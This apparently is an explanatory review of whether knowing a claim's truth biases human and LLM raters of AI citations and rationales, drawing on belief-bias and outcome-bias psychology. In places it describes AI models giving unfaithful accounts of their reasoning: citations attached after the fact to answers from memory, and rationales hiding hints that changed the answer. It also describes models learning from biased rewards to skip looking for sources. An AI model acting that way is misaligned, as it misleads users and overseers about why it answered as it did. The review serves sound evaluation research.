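# Judging AI systems' reasons and citations: does knowing whether a claim is true bias the raters?

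## What raters are asked to judge, and how they come to know the truth

Chatbots and search assistants built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) now usually support their answers with reasons, links to web pages and quotes from documents. Companies and researchers pay people to rate this supporting material, and increasingly they use another language model, called an LLM grader, instead. The ratings should reflect how good the evidence is, but a rater who already knows whether the answer is true may find it hard to ignore this when scoring. Psychologists call related habits belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is) and outcome bias (judging a decision by how things turned out).

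### One claim, four questions

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and giving them to the model along with the question.) Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the system answers Berlin, citing a document about how good Berlin's nightlife is. The answer is the *claim*, a statement by an AI system that is either true or false. The document is the *citation*, a source or quotation that the system offers as evidence. Suppose the system also writes that Berlin must be the capital because the German parliament sits there. That addition, which is not in the original example, is a *rationale*, the reasons a system states for its claim.

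*Correctness* is whether the claim is true, regardless of what the system offered for it. The claim here is correct. *Support* is whether the cited source, taken as it stands, contains or implies the claim. This source doesn't, because someone could read all about the clubs and still not know which city is the capital. *Plausibility* is whether the rationale sounds convincing. To many readers it probably does, although the argument is weak, since the Dutch parliament sits in The Hague and the Dutch capital is Amsterdam. *Faithfulness* is whether the rationale or citation reports what in fact produced the answer. In the night-life case it doesn't, because the answer came from the model's training and the model then attached a document in which the word "Berlin" happens to occur. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization.

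If the cited document instead named Berlin as the capital, the citation would support the claim. It might still be unfaithful, and raters could not tell from what is on the screen.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined a test that raters can use to judge whether a cited passage, P, supports a claim, s, read as of a given date. The claim passes if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", at whatever level of confidence the researchers choose. The reader may have to work out the answer from the passage. In one example, the claim is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the passage gives his date of birth and the month of release, so the reader has to do the subtraction. The reader does not have to decide whether the passage is right, because Rashkin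 and colleagues deliberately treat the quality of the source as a separate thing to measure.

A false claim can therefore have support. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that backs each answer with a verbatim quotation. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. That rating is debatable, since a page can report a slogan without asserting it, but raters also marked as supported the answer that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, which rested on a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of the answers both supported and "plausible", which here means only a reasonable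 reply to the question. Raters who checked the same answers for truth passed 22.4%.

In the same paper, the researchers also deliberately gave true claims useless citations. They paired reference answers to 115 factual questions with different pieces of evidence. Raters accepted 83.5% of the answers as supported and reasonable when the evidence was the paragraph that human annotators had picked out, 19.1% when it was the first sentence of the Wikipedia article, and 3.5% when it was a random sentence from that article. So raters do look at the evidence, and a true answer does not earn a good mark by itself. But the comparison contains no false claims with equally good evidence, so it can't show whether truth also raises the score.

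*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines an explanation's plausibility as how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can convince people whether or not the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation.

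Researchers test faithfulness by changing the model's input. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a small open model answer questions from five retrieved passages. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the Ledger article was still there. This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set drawn from the wider web. The test measures how easily planted words change a citation, so it is only indirect evidence about ordinary answers.

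Researchers test rationales in a similar way. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions. Across twelve models, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. All such tests are proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that their results can vary by task and model.

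Raters can score *evidence quality*, which is how well the rationale or citation justifies the claim. Support is a large part of this, and correctness should not affect the score. A hurried rater may score plausibility instead of evidence quality.

### Who rates, and what the ratings are for

The contractors who rated GopherCite's answers also helped train it. DeepMind kept only those who agreed closely enough with its own researchers on a trial set. It used their judgements on 33,242 pairs of answers to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. DeepMind used the reward model's predictions to pick the best of many drafts and, in other versions, to adjust GopherCite through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). On short factual questions, picking the best of 64 drafts raised the share of answers that raters called supported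 and reasonable from 50.4% to 80.0%. But a reward model learns the raters' habits along with their good judgement. The 80.0% figure also comes from raters' judgements, so it would not reveal a bias shared by the people who trained the system and the people who tested it.

Ratings also go into benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems. For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited specialists in 32 fields, from medicine to music, to write questions from their own work and then rate AI systems' answers. The specialists separately scored each claim's factual correctness, its support and the reliability of its source.

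Buyers of AI products see a similar kind of figure. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, used LLM graders to compare 14 models that write research reports with links. For the commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The share of citations whose page supported the specific claim ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. They call this share "factual accuracy", but the grader only compared each claim with the cited page, so it measures support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark with higher scores, 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The models and questions differ, so the grading may not explain the whole gap, but a buyer who sees only one of these figures could be misled.

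Ratings are hardest to use for overseeing systems that know more than the rater. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) deals with research-level mathematics, where the person checking a solution may have no answer to compare it with and so can judge only the quality of the argument. Two of the LLM graders in that paper scored more than half of the wrong solutions above the grader's own average for the problem. Of 112 wrong solutions that one grader had overrated and a different scoring method had marked down, 71% skipped over steps without justifying them.

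### How the truth gets in

Raters often know whether a claim is true without being told. The specialists in *EXPERTQA* had formal training and at least three years of work in their field, so they would often recognise a claim as true or false before opening the source. Some researchers want this knowledge to affect the score. Menick and colleagues told their raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. Others try to exclude it. Under the guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators must check each sentence of a report only against a supplied set of texts. This narrows the task, but annotators may still know whether a sentence is true.

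Raters can also learn the truth more directly, from an answer key. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), the LLM grader receives a statistics question, the correct solution and the solution to be marked, in that order. It scores correctness, explanation and reasoning separately, so it has already been given the key when it judges the working. DeepMind avoided this when it checked whether GopherCite's answers were true. The raters who could see lists of correct and incorrect answers did not see the quotations, and a separate exercise scored how well the quotations supported the answers. Those lists could not affect the support scores, although the raters' general knowledge still could.

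A rater may also work out the answer before reading what the system wrote, or look it up. Participants in the *Confirmation bias* (2025) experiment do both in one session. They face a hard question with two possible answers and mark on a slider how sure they are of each, so they have a guess before they read the AI's reasons. Then they see the AI's answer and spend time researching it online, so they may also have search results before they reach a verdict.

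The participants also learn that the AI is usually, but not always, right. This is weaker information because it concerns the system's record rather than the specific claim. Someone who knows that a model is right nine times in ten has good reason to expect its next claim to be true, but much weaker reason to think that the citation given for it is good.

### Knowing and merely believing

Any of these routes can leave a rater with a false belief. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on topics the specialists had chosen. Hidden among the claims were some that the researchers already knew to be true or false, and the specialists got 60.8% of these right. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so even if the specialists got every correct claim wrong, they must also have mislabelled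 about a quarter of the errors. Their accuracy reached 90.9% after four rounds in which AI agents challenged the existing verdicts with evidence and the specialists only had to decide which side had the better case.

Answer keys are sometimes wrong too. Young cites an estimate that about 6.7% of the official answers are mistaken in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

Raters act on what they believe, and the belief can push the score in either direction. A specialist who wrongly thinks a claim is false may mark down good evidence for it. Suppose a rater correctly judges 60% of true claims and 60% of false ones, and scores the evidence purely by belief. They would give high marks to the evidence for 60% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones. Someone who compared only those two figures would see a modest preference for true claims, even though the evidence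 had played no part in the scores.

### The question, and what hangs on it

Does a rater who knows that one claim is true and another is false score the evidence for the two claims differently, even when it is equally good?

If so, raters give too much credit to weak evidence for true claims and too little to good evidence for false ones. For example, a rater who knows that Berlin is the capital might overrate the argument from the German parliament. If a system accurately cites a respected reference work on a point where the work is out of date, a rater who knows the right answer may call this bad citing. The developers would then try to fix how the system cites, when the problem is what it reads.

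The damage could be worst in training. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents whose developers had rewarded them for correct final answers. On citation faithfulness, none of the three beat its starting model by more than two percentage points on any of the four question sets, and one did slightly worse. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points. Raters who score the evidence by whether the claim is true would be giving much the same reward for correct answers.

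## When knowledge of the truth is a bias, and how to measure it

It can be reasonable for raters to let the truth of a claim affect how they score its evidence. If true claims usually come with better evidence than false ones, the truth of a claim is a clue to the quality of its evidence, and a rater who finds the evidence hard to interpret may want to use that clue. A physicist who reads a report of a perpetual-motion machine has good reason to suspect a bad measurement before finding one. Scientists do seem to judge research partly in this way. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, tested advanced graduate students in the sciences and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups judged research reports to be better when they agreed with what the readers already believed.

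### The case for using the truth

An invented example shows how knowing whether a claim is true can help a rater judge its evidence. Suppose 80% of true claims and 40% of false claims have good evidence, and a non-expert rater has to accept or reject the evidence for each claim. Good evidence looks good to the rater 80% of the time, and poor evidence looks good 35% of the time.

In an example with 100 true claims, 80 have good evidence, but it looks poor to the rater in 16 cases. The other 20 have poor evidence, which looks poor in 13 cases. So when the evidence for a true claim looks poor, it is good 16 times out of 29, and a rater who wants to be right as often as possible should accept it anyway. A rater who accepts the evidence for every true claim is right 80 times out of 100, compared with 77 for one who goes by how the evidence looks. With false claims, the rater does best to go by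 how the evidence looks.

But the rater now accepts all 20 poor citations attached to true claims, and would have caught 13 of them by reading them honestly. Although the scores are slightly more accurate than before, a developer can't use them to find out which true answers have bad citations.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, explain when a judge can fairly use a clue like this. If a surgeon operates and the patient dies, the death may be a clue to the quality of the decision, because the surgeon may have known things about the patient that the judge doesn't. Baron and Hershey call this Actor Information. So researchers can't establish a bias just by showing that people take outcomes into account. They first have to give the judge everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

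In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has stopped him working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician goes ahead with the operation. Participants read all of this and learn either that the operation succeeded or that the man died. Since they know the odds the physician knew, the outcome should not affect how they rate the decision.

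For a citation, the equivalent step is to show the rater the whole source instead of a snippet. A rater who sees only two sentences of a long article can reasonably use the truth of the claim as a clue to what the rest of the article contains. Showing the whole source only partly solves this problem. Anyone can understand an 8% risk of death, but a rater can have the full text of a medical trial and still be unable to tell whether it supports the claim. For that rater, the truth of the claim remains a useful clue, however much material the researchers supply.

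### Counting correctness twice

The main reply is that developers can measure correctness separately, and they want the evidence score to add something to it. An unbiased evidence score may still be higher on average for true claims, because their evidence may be better on average. But it shouldn't differ between a true and a false claim whose evidence is equally good. In symbols, an unbiased rater satisfies

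P(accept | evidence quality, true) = P(accept | evidence quality, false).

A rater who uses the truth of a claim as a clue breaks this rule. Combining the evidence score with a correctness score then counts correctness twice, because the evidence score already reflects it.

Baccini and Hartmann (2022), in *The Myside Bias in Argument Evaluation*, give a mathematical version of the distinction. They measure the strength of an argument A for a claim B by its likelihood ratio,

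x = P(A | B is false) / P(A | B is true).

A smaller x means a stronger argument. If x is 1/2, the argument doubles the odds that the claim is true. This number doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand. A biased person instead uses a perceived ratio, which does:

x′ = 2x(1 − b)^γ / (b^γ + (1 − b)^γ).

Here b is the person's prior probability that the claim is true, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the distortion. If γ = 1/2 and an argument has x = 1/2, someone who is 90% sure the claim is true gets x′ = 1/4 and so treats the argument as quadrupling the odds. Someone who is 90% sure it is false gets x′ = 3/4 and treats the same argument as raising the odds by only a third. The first person would even treat an irrelevant argument (x = 1) as doubling the odds.

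As b approaches 1, x′ approaches zero for any argument, so a rater who was certain of the claim would find every argument for it conclusive. It seems unlikely that real people behave this way, so the formula probably describes the direction of the bias better than its size.

Baccini and Hartmann then argue that the bias can be rational. Suppose a person learns both the argument and that the claim fits their other beliefs. If these two pieces of evidence are independent given whether the claim is true, their likelihood ratios multiply, and under certain conditions the product is x′. On this account, the person has judged the argument correctly and combined it with a second piece of evidence.

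I think this justifies the person's final belief but not the rater's behavior, because the rater's job is to report x for the argument alone.

 

Fit with other beliefs may also be counted twice, since it normally already helps to set the belief b, as Baccini and Hartmann acknowledge.

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) shows how much double counting can mislead people. In its model, a person receives a series of signals about whether A or B is true. Half of the signals are clear and are right two-thirds of the time, and the other half are ambiguous. The person interprets each ambiguous signal to fit their current belief, remembers only that interpretation, and then updates their belief based on it.

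Suppose A is true, and two people start out 75% and 25% confident in it. Both see three clear signals for A, one clear signal for B and three ambiguous ones. If they ignored the ambiguous signals, which carry no information, they would end up 92% and 57% confident in A. In the model they end up at 99% and 14%, so the second person moves away from the truth even though the evidence favours it.

Fryer and colleagues point out that interpreting an ambiguous signal according to one's prior belief is close to the best policy for someone who has to act immediately. The mistake is to store that interpretation as if it were the evidence. Ratings create the same problem. A rater's guess that a true claim probably has a good source may be sensible, but the data file records only "accepted", and anyone who uses it will assume that the rater found support in the source.

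In an online experiment with over 600 people, Fryer and colleagues found that prior beliefs predicted how people interpreted summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty. The interpretations of people at the two extremes of prior belief differed by 0.8 standard deviations. Fryer and colleagues concede that an experiment can't really rule out rational updating, because participants might have had richer background beliefs that justified their answers. So experiments on raters probably can't settle whether they are rational, but they can measure whether scores depend on the truth when the evidence is equally good, which is what a developer needs to know.

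### Why ordinary ratings can't reveal the bias

It might seem enough to take a set of existing ratings and check whether true claims get higher evidence scores. Go back to the rater in the first example, and suppose that this person ignores the truth and accepts whatever evidence looks good. The acceptance rates are then:

- true claims: 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 71%
- false claims: 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 53%

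The 18-point gap comes entirely from the fact that true claims have better evidence more often. The rater has no bias at all.

A researcher could try to correct for this by comparing only claims whose evidence is equally good. But this requires a separate measure of evidence quality, which may contain the same bias if it comes from other raters who know whether the claims are true.

Psychologists who study performance ratings have a similar difficulty with halo, the tendency of a person's scores on different qualities to rise and fall together. A student may get high marks for both grammar and argument because good writers tend to be good at both ("true" halo), or because the examiner liked the essay and marked everything up ("illusory" halo). In an earlier review quoted by Eckes and Jin (2022), Murphy and colleagues wrote that the correlations researchers observe nearly always mix the two.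 *Nature and consequences of halo error* recommends that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes, partly because nobody had found a way to separate true halo from illusory halo.

### A crossed design

The way round this is to build the test items so that truth and evidence quality vary independently. Researchers call this a crossed design. It needs four kinds of item, including true claims with poor evidence (Berlin is the capital of Germany, with an article about nightlife) and false claims with good evidence (an out-of-date figure, with an accurate quotation from a respected reference work). Suppose a rater accepts the evidence at these invented rates:

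| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 90% | 70% |
| Poor evidence | 50% | 20% |

Write GT for the acceptance rate with good evidence and a true claim, PF for poor evidence and a false claim, and so on. Three quantities summarise the table:

- **Effect of evidence quality** = [(GT − PT) + (GF − PF)] / 2 = (40 + 50) / 2 = 45 points
- **Correctness effect** = [(GT − GF) + (PT − PF)] / 2 = (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 points
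- **Interaction** = (GT − PT) − (GF − PF) = 40 − 50 = −10 points

The rater pays attention to the evidence, but also gives a true claim 25 points that its evidence doesn't justify. The negative interaction means that evidence quality affects the score less when the claim is true.

Averaged over true and false claims, this rater accepts good evidence 80% of the time and poor evidence 35% of the time, just like the unbiased rater. But on the ordinary mix of claims, where 80% of true and 40% of false ones have good evidence, the biased rater accepts 82% of the evidence for true claims and 40% of the evidence for false ones. True claims now pass about twice as often as false ones, compared with 1.3 times as often with the unbiased rater, so a developer could easily mistake an accepted citation for a strong sign that a claim is true. The extra predictive power comes from the rater's knowledge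 of the answers, and users who don't know the answers won't get it from the citations.

The developer couldn't discover this from the totals. A rater who made no mistakes would produce the same totals if 82% of the true claims and 40% of the false claims had good evidence.

Researchers also have to decide whether the same person should rate both versions of an item. In Baron and Hershey's first experiment, 20 students rated both the successful and the unsuccessful version of each case. They gave both versions the same rating in 46.4% of the pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Repeating answers makes a bias look smaller than it is. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication with 692 people, did not have the same people rate both versions. Raters of citations could likewise see only one version of each claim.

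### Leniency and discrimination

A correctness effect of 25 points could come from two faults. The rater may read the evidence equally well for true and false claims but accept weaker evidence for the true ones. Or the rater may stop reading carefully once they know a claim is true. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two.

The theory assumes that each piece of evidence gives the rater an impression of strength. Good evidence gives a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, so some poor evidence seems stronger than some good evidence. The rater accepts whatever comes above a threshold. Let H be the share of good evidence that the rater accepts, and F the share of poor evidence. The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.2) = −0.84. Then

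d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The first measure, d′, is sensitivity, which is how far apart good and poor evidence seem to the rater. The second, c, is the criterion, which is the rater's threshold for calling evidence good. A negative c means a lenient rater, and a positive c means a strict one.

For true claims in the table, H is 0.9 and F is 0.5, so d′ is 1.28 and c is −0.64. For false claims, H is 0.7 and F is 0.2, so d′ is 1.37 and c is 0.16. The rater tells good evidence from poor about equally well in both cases, but is much more lenient when the claim is true. The interaction of −10 points made the rater look worse at judging evidence for true claims, mostly because it was measured in percentage points, and a rater who already accepts 90% of good evidence has little room to accept more.

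*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) describes real data with the same pattern. People judged whether the conclusions of short logical arguments followed from the premises. When the conclusion was believable ("some addictive things are not cigarettes"), they accepted 86% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones, a difference of 25 points. When it was unbelievable ("some cigarettes are not addictive things"), they accepted 68% and 32%, a difference of 36 points. Many researchers had taken results like these to mean that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions. Rotello and Heit argue that people were simply more willing to accept believable ones, although psychologists dispute how generally this holds.

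They also warn that a common way of reporting such data can mislead. Researchers often compare accuracy on "congruent" items, where belief and logic support the same answer, with accuracy on "incongruent" items, where they conflict. In the invented table, the rater judges 85% of congruent items correctly (accepting good evidence for true claims and rejecting poor evidence for false ones) and 60% of incongruent items. This 25-point gap is the correctness effect calculated in a different way. It appears even if the rater's sensitivity never changes, so it doesn't show that conflict makes people reason badly.

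Rotello and Heit found such a gap in an experiment whose arguments had no believable or unbelievable content. One group was told that 85% of the arguments were valid and another that 15% were, but both groups saw the same arguments, half of which were valid. If we treat the first group's answers as the "believable" ones, accuracy is 74% for congruent items and 44% for incongruent ones. People became more lenient just because they expected more valid arguments. Raters who expect true claims to have good sources might likewise be more lenient when they know a claim is true.

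A second invented rater skims the source when the claim is true. They accept good evidence for true claims 75% of the time and poor evidence 65% of the time, and treat false claims as the first rater does. The correctness effect is again 25 points, but d′ for true claims drops to 0.29.

| Rater and type of claim | H | F | H − F (points) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater, true claims | 90% | 50% | 40 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
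| Skimming rater, true claims | 75% | 65% | 10 | 0.29 | −0.53 |
| Both raters, false claims | 70% | 20% | 50 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Rotello and Heit, believable | 86% | 61% | 25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Rotello and Heit, unbelievable | 68% | 32% | 36 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The two raters need different remedies. The lenient rater still notices the difference between good and poor evidence, so developers could ask for a graded score instead of a yes or no and apply a stricter cut-off to true claims. They could also define more clearly what counts as good enough. These changes would help little with the skimming rater, whose scores for true claims contain almost no information about the evidence. That rater has to read the source again, perhaps with more time or with an instruction to mark the sentence that supports the claim. Hiding whether the claim is true could help with both faults, if the rater doesn't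 already know.

The formula for d′ is valid only if impressions of good and poor evidence vary by the same amount. If they don't, a change in leniency alone can change d′. Researchers can't check this from yes-or-no answers in a single condition, so they often also ask people how confident they are.

### Blind and informed raters

A crossed design still doesn't show that knowing the truth causes the correctness effect. True and false claims may differ in ways that the researchers missed. For example, good evidence for a false claim is hard to find or write, so it may be slightly worse than the good evidence for a true one. Raters might then be right to give it a lower score.

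The solution is to add a third factor. Researchers randomly assign raters to two groups and give both groups the same items, but tell only one group which claims are true. Suppose the informed group produces the rates in the four-cell table, with a correctness effect of 25 points, and the blind group produces these:

| Blind raters | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 83% | 77% |
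| Poor evidence | 38% | 32% |

The blind group's correctness effect is 6 points. It may come from flaws in the items or from the raters' own guesses about the truth. The effect of being told is the difference between the groups:

correctness effect (informed) − correctness effect (blind) = 25 − 6 = 19 points.

Both groups rated the same items, so flaws in the items should affect both about equally, and the subtraction removes them. Because raters were randomly assigned, the groups shouldn't differ systematically in skill or strictness. Comparing only true with false claims, or only informed with blind raters, isn't enough to isolate the bias. If informed raters accepted more of everything, that would show that the information had made them more lenient overall, but not that they favoured true claims.

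Psychologists have long used this kind of comparison. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment by Fischhoff in which some people learned how a story ended and others didn't. Those who knew the ending had to estimate how probable the others would think it was. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities the others actually gave. So asking informed raters to imagine that they don't know the truth probably isn't a good substitute for hiding it from them.

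Fischhoff also told some participants that a different outcome had occurred. Researchers could do the same with citations by telling some raters that a claim is true and others that it is false, while keeping the wording and source the same. This would test the effect of belief more cleanly, but it requires misleading some of the raters.

The comparison between groups measures the effect of being told whether a claim is true. If the blind raters already know many of the answers, this effect is smaller than the effect of knowing. For example, nearly everyone knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany, so both groups' ratings would be about the same even if this knowledge badly biased all of them. To measure the effect of knowing, researchers need claims that the blind raters can't judge from memory.

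### What a biased reward teaches a model

Suppose developers train a model on the ratings, and its reward for an answer is the probability that a rater accepts the evidence. With the unbiased rater, replacing a poor source with a good one raises the reward by 0.45, whether or not the claim is true. With the lenient rater, it raises the reward by 0.40 for a true claim and 0.50 for a false one. With the skimming rater, it raises the reward by only 0.10 for a true claim. A model that is usually right would then gain little by looking for better sources, and if looking takes much extra work, it may learn not to look.

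The bias also narrows the gap in scores between reporting a source and answering from memory when the two disagree. For example, the best available source may be authoritative but out of date, while the model has the right answer from its training but no source for it. The model can report the source's claim, which is false but well supported, or it can answer from memory and cite a loosely related page, which gives a true claim with poor evidence. The unbiased rater scores the first option 0.80 and the second 0.35, while the lenient rater scores them 0.70 and 0.50.

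Most developers would also reward correct answers directly. Suppose they add 0.3 for a correct answer, a bonus small enough that reporting the source still scores higher than answering from memory with a useless citation, by 0.80 to 0.65. With the lenient rater's scores, the order reverses, and answering from memory scores higher by 0.80 to 0.70. The developers chose a weight for correctness without realising that the evidence score already partly rewarded it. The model learns to answer from memory and add a citation, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

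This is a problem even when the user gets the right answer, because users often need the citation to tell whether the answer is right. A model that has learned to attach loosely related pages to answers from memory will do the same when those answers are wrong. If developers only want correct answers, they can openly raise the bonus for correctness without changing the evidence score.

When nobody has an answer key, raters give higher scores to evidence for claims they believe, which rewards the model for telling them what they already think. A reward model trained on those scores has no direct access to the truth either. It predicts the scores from the text, so it may learn to favour claims that sound familiar.

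## Psychology experiments on belief, outcomes and the judgement of arguments

Psychologists have tested how belief affects the judgement of arguments since the 1920s. In the most useful experiments, researchers kept an argument the same and varied how believable its conclusion was, or kept a decision the same and varied its result. The participants were mostly students, scientists and doctors, and none were rating AI systems.

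### Valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions

The standard experiment on belief bias uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used syllogisms in which swapping two terms changed how believable the conclusion was but not the logic. For example, if no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, then some addictive things are not cigarettes. If "cigarettes" and "addictive things" change places, the argument is still valid, but its conclusion is now that some cigarettes are not addictive.

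The researchers made an invalid argument with a believable conclusion by putting the first conclusion after the second pair of premises. The premises were that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Everyone knows the conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from these premises, because every addictive thing could still be an expensive cigarette.

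The participants were students at Plymouth Polytechnic. Most of them read the premises inside a passage of about 80 words, written like a newspaper article. The instructions told them to assume that everything in the passage was true, and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. They accepted the conclusions at these rates:

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
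|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Participants had only to judge the logic, but belief had a larger effect than logic in all three experiments. Averaged over valid and invalid arguments, a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 65 points in the first experiment, 39 in the second and 50 in the third. Validity raised it by 19, 35 and 36 points. In the first experiment, participants accepted believable conclusions equally often from valid and invalid arguments.

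Evans and colleagues tested several other explanations for their result. One group in the second experiment saw the premises alone, in case the newspaper style had distracted people from them. Another group gave no explanations, since having to explain an answer might have changed it. The four groups in that experiment didn't differ reliably.

In the second experiment, 48 people explained their answers aloud. When they judged a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, 29 accepted it, and 24 of these mentioned both premises. Of the 19 who rejected it, only one mentioned both premises, and 14 brought in irrelevant information. Evans and colleagues suspect that some of these explanations were rationalisations that people thought up after deciding. But across all three experiments, when people left out a premise or mentioned something irrelevant, their answers depended almost entirely on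 whether the conclusion was believable.

The bias also doesn't seem to be limited to a few illogical people, because the same person apparently followed logic on one occasion and belief on another. In the third experiment, each person judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, in slightly different logical forms. Of the 16 people who accepted one form, 9 accepted the other, compared with 8 of the 16 who rejected the first.

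### More lenient, or worse at judging?

In each experiment, validity affected acceptance more when the conclusion was unbelievable. In the second, it changed acceptance by 49 points for unbelievable conclusions and 20 for believable ones. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, compares two explanations of this pattern. The first, selective scrutiny, is that people examine the logic only if they find the conclusion hard to believe, and otherwise accept it. The second, misinterpreted necessity, is that people may not understand that a conclusion can be consistent with the premises without following from them, so they rely on belief when the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out.

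Raters can make an error similar to misinterpreted necessity when they judge citations. For example, a page about Berlin's nightlife is consistent with Berlin being the capital, but it doesn't support that claim. A rater who asks only whether the page is consistent with the claim will accept the citation, and will feel even safer doing so if the claim is true.

Evans and colleagues also suggest that people simply had much stronger reason to accept the believable conclusions than to reject the unbelievable ones. In a separate test, people rated the "true" conclusions close to the top of a seven-point scale, but the "false" ones only about a point below the middle.

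In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit challenged the starting point of all these explanations. They argued that people tell valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, and are only more willing to say "valid" when they do. *The neural correlates of belief bias* gives the acceptance rates from one of their experiments, which correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of 0.80 for believable conclusions and 0.94 for unbelievable ones, a fairly small difference.

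The same calculation gives a different result for the 1983 data. In the second experiment, d′ is 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, and in the third it is 0.90 and 1.63. By this measure, people appear to have been worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was believable. These figures are rough because they pool the answers of people who each judged only one or two arguments of each kind. Evans and colleagues also collected only yes-or-no answers, and the critics want confidence ratings as well, to check whether plain d′ is a fair measure.

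The choice of measure depends on how people decide. d′ assumes that arguments vary continuously in how strong they seem. *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Klauer, Musch and Naumer, 2000) instead used a model in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. This model has three unknowns for each type of conclusion: the chance of detecting a valid argument, the chance of detecting an invalid one, and the tendency to guess "valid". But the usual experiment yields only two numbers for each type, the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments, which are too few to estimate all three unknowns.

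For the believable conclusions in the second experiment, people accepted 86% of the valid arguments and 66% of the invalid ones. These rates fit a person who detects 20% of both valid and invalid arguments and otherwise guesses "valid" about 82% of the time. They fit equally well a person who detects 59% of the valid arguments and none of the invalid ones, and otherwise guesses "valid" 66% of the time. Klauer and colleagues concluded from 22 studies that such data are too sparse to decide between the theories.

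To get more information, researchers can make people more or less lenient, or ask how confident they are, and then plot the share of valid arguments people accept against the share of invalid arguments they accept. A detect-or-guess model predicts a straight line, and the continuous model usually predicts a curve. Dube, Rotello and Heit found curves. Defenders of the detect-or-guess model replied that the line is straight when people only answer "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most experiments, and that belief affects more than just leniency.

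Later experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. In *The SDT model of belief bias* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2013), believability affected accuracy for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. The effect on accuracy disappeared when people had to answer quickly, and among people with low cognitive capacity. Selective scrutiny could explain this, because people can reason better about conclusions they doubt only if they have the time and ability to reason well, and if the problem is hard enough for extra effort to matter.

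*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) describes a way to remove leniency, a general willingness to say "valid". People saw two syllogisms side by side and had to say which one was valid. If the conclusions are equally believable, leniency doesn't help anyone choose. In two experiments with this design, belief had no detectable effect. But when people could see only one set of premises at a time, they did better with unbelievable conclusions, and the size of this effect depended on their cognitive ability and thinking style.

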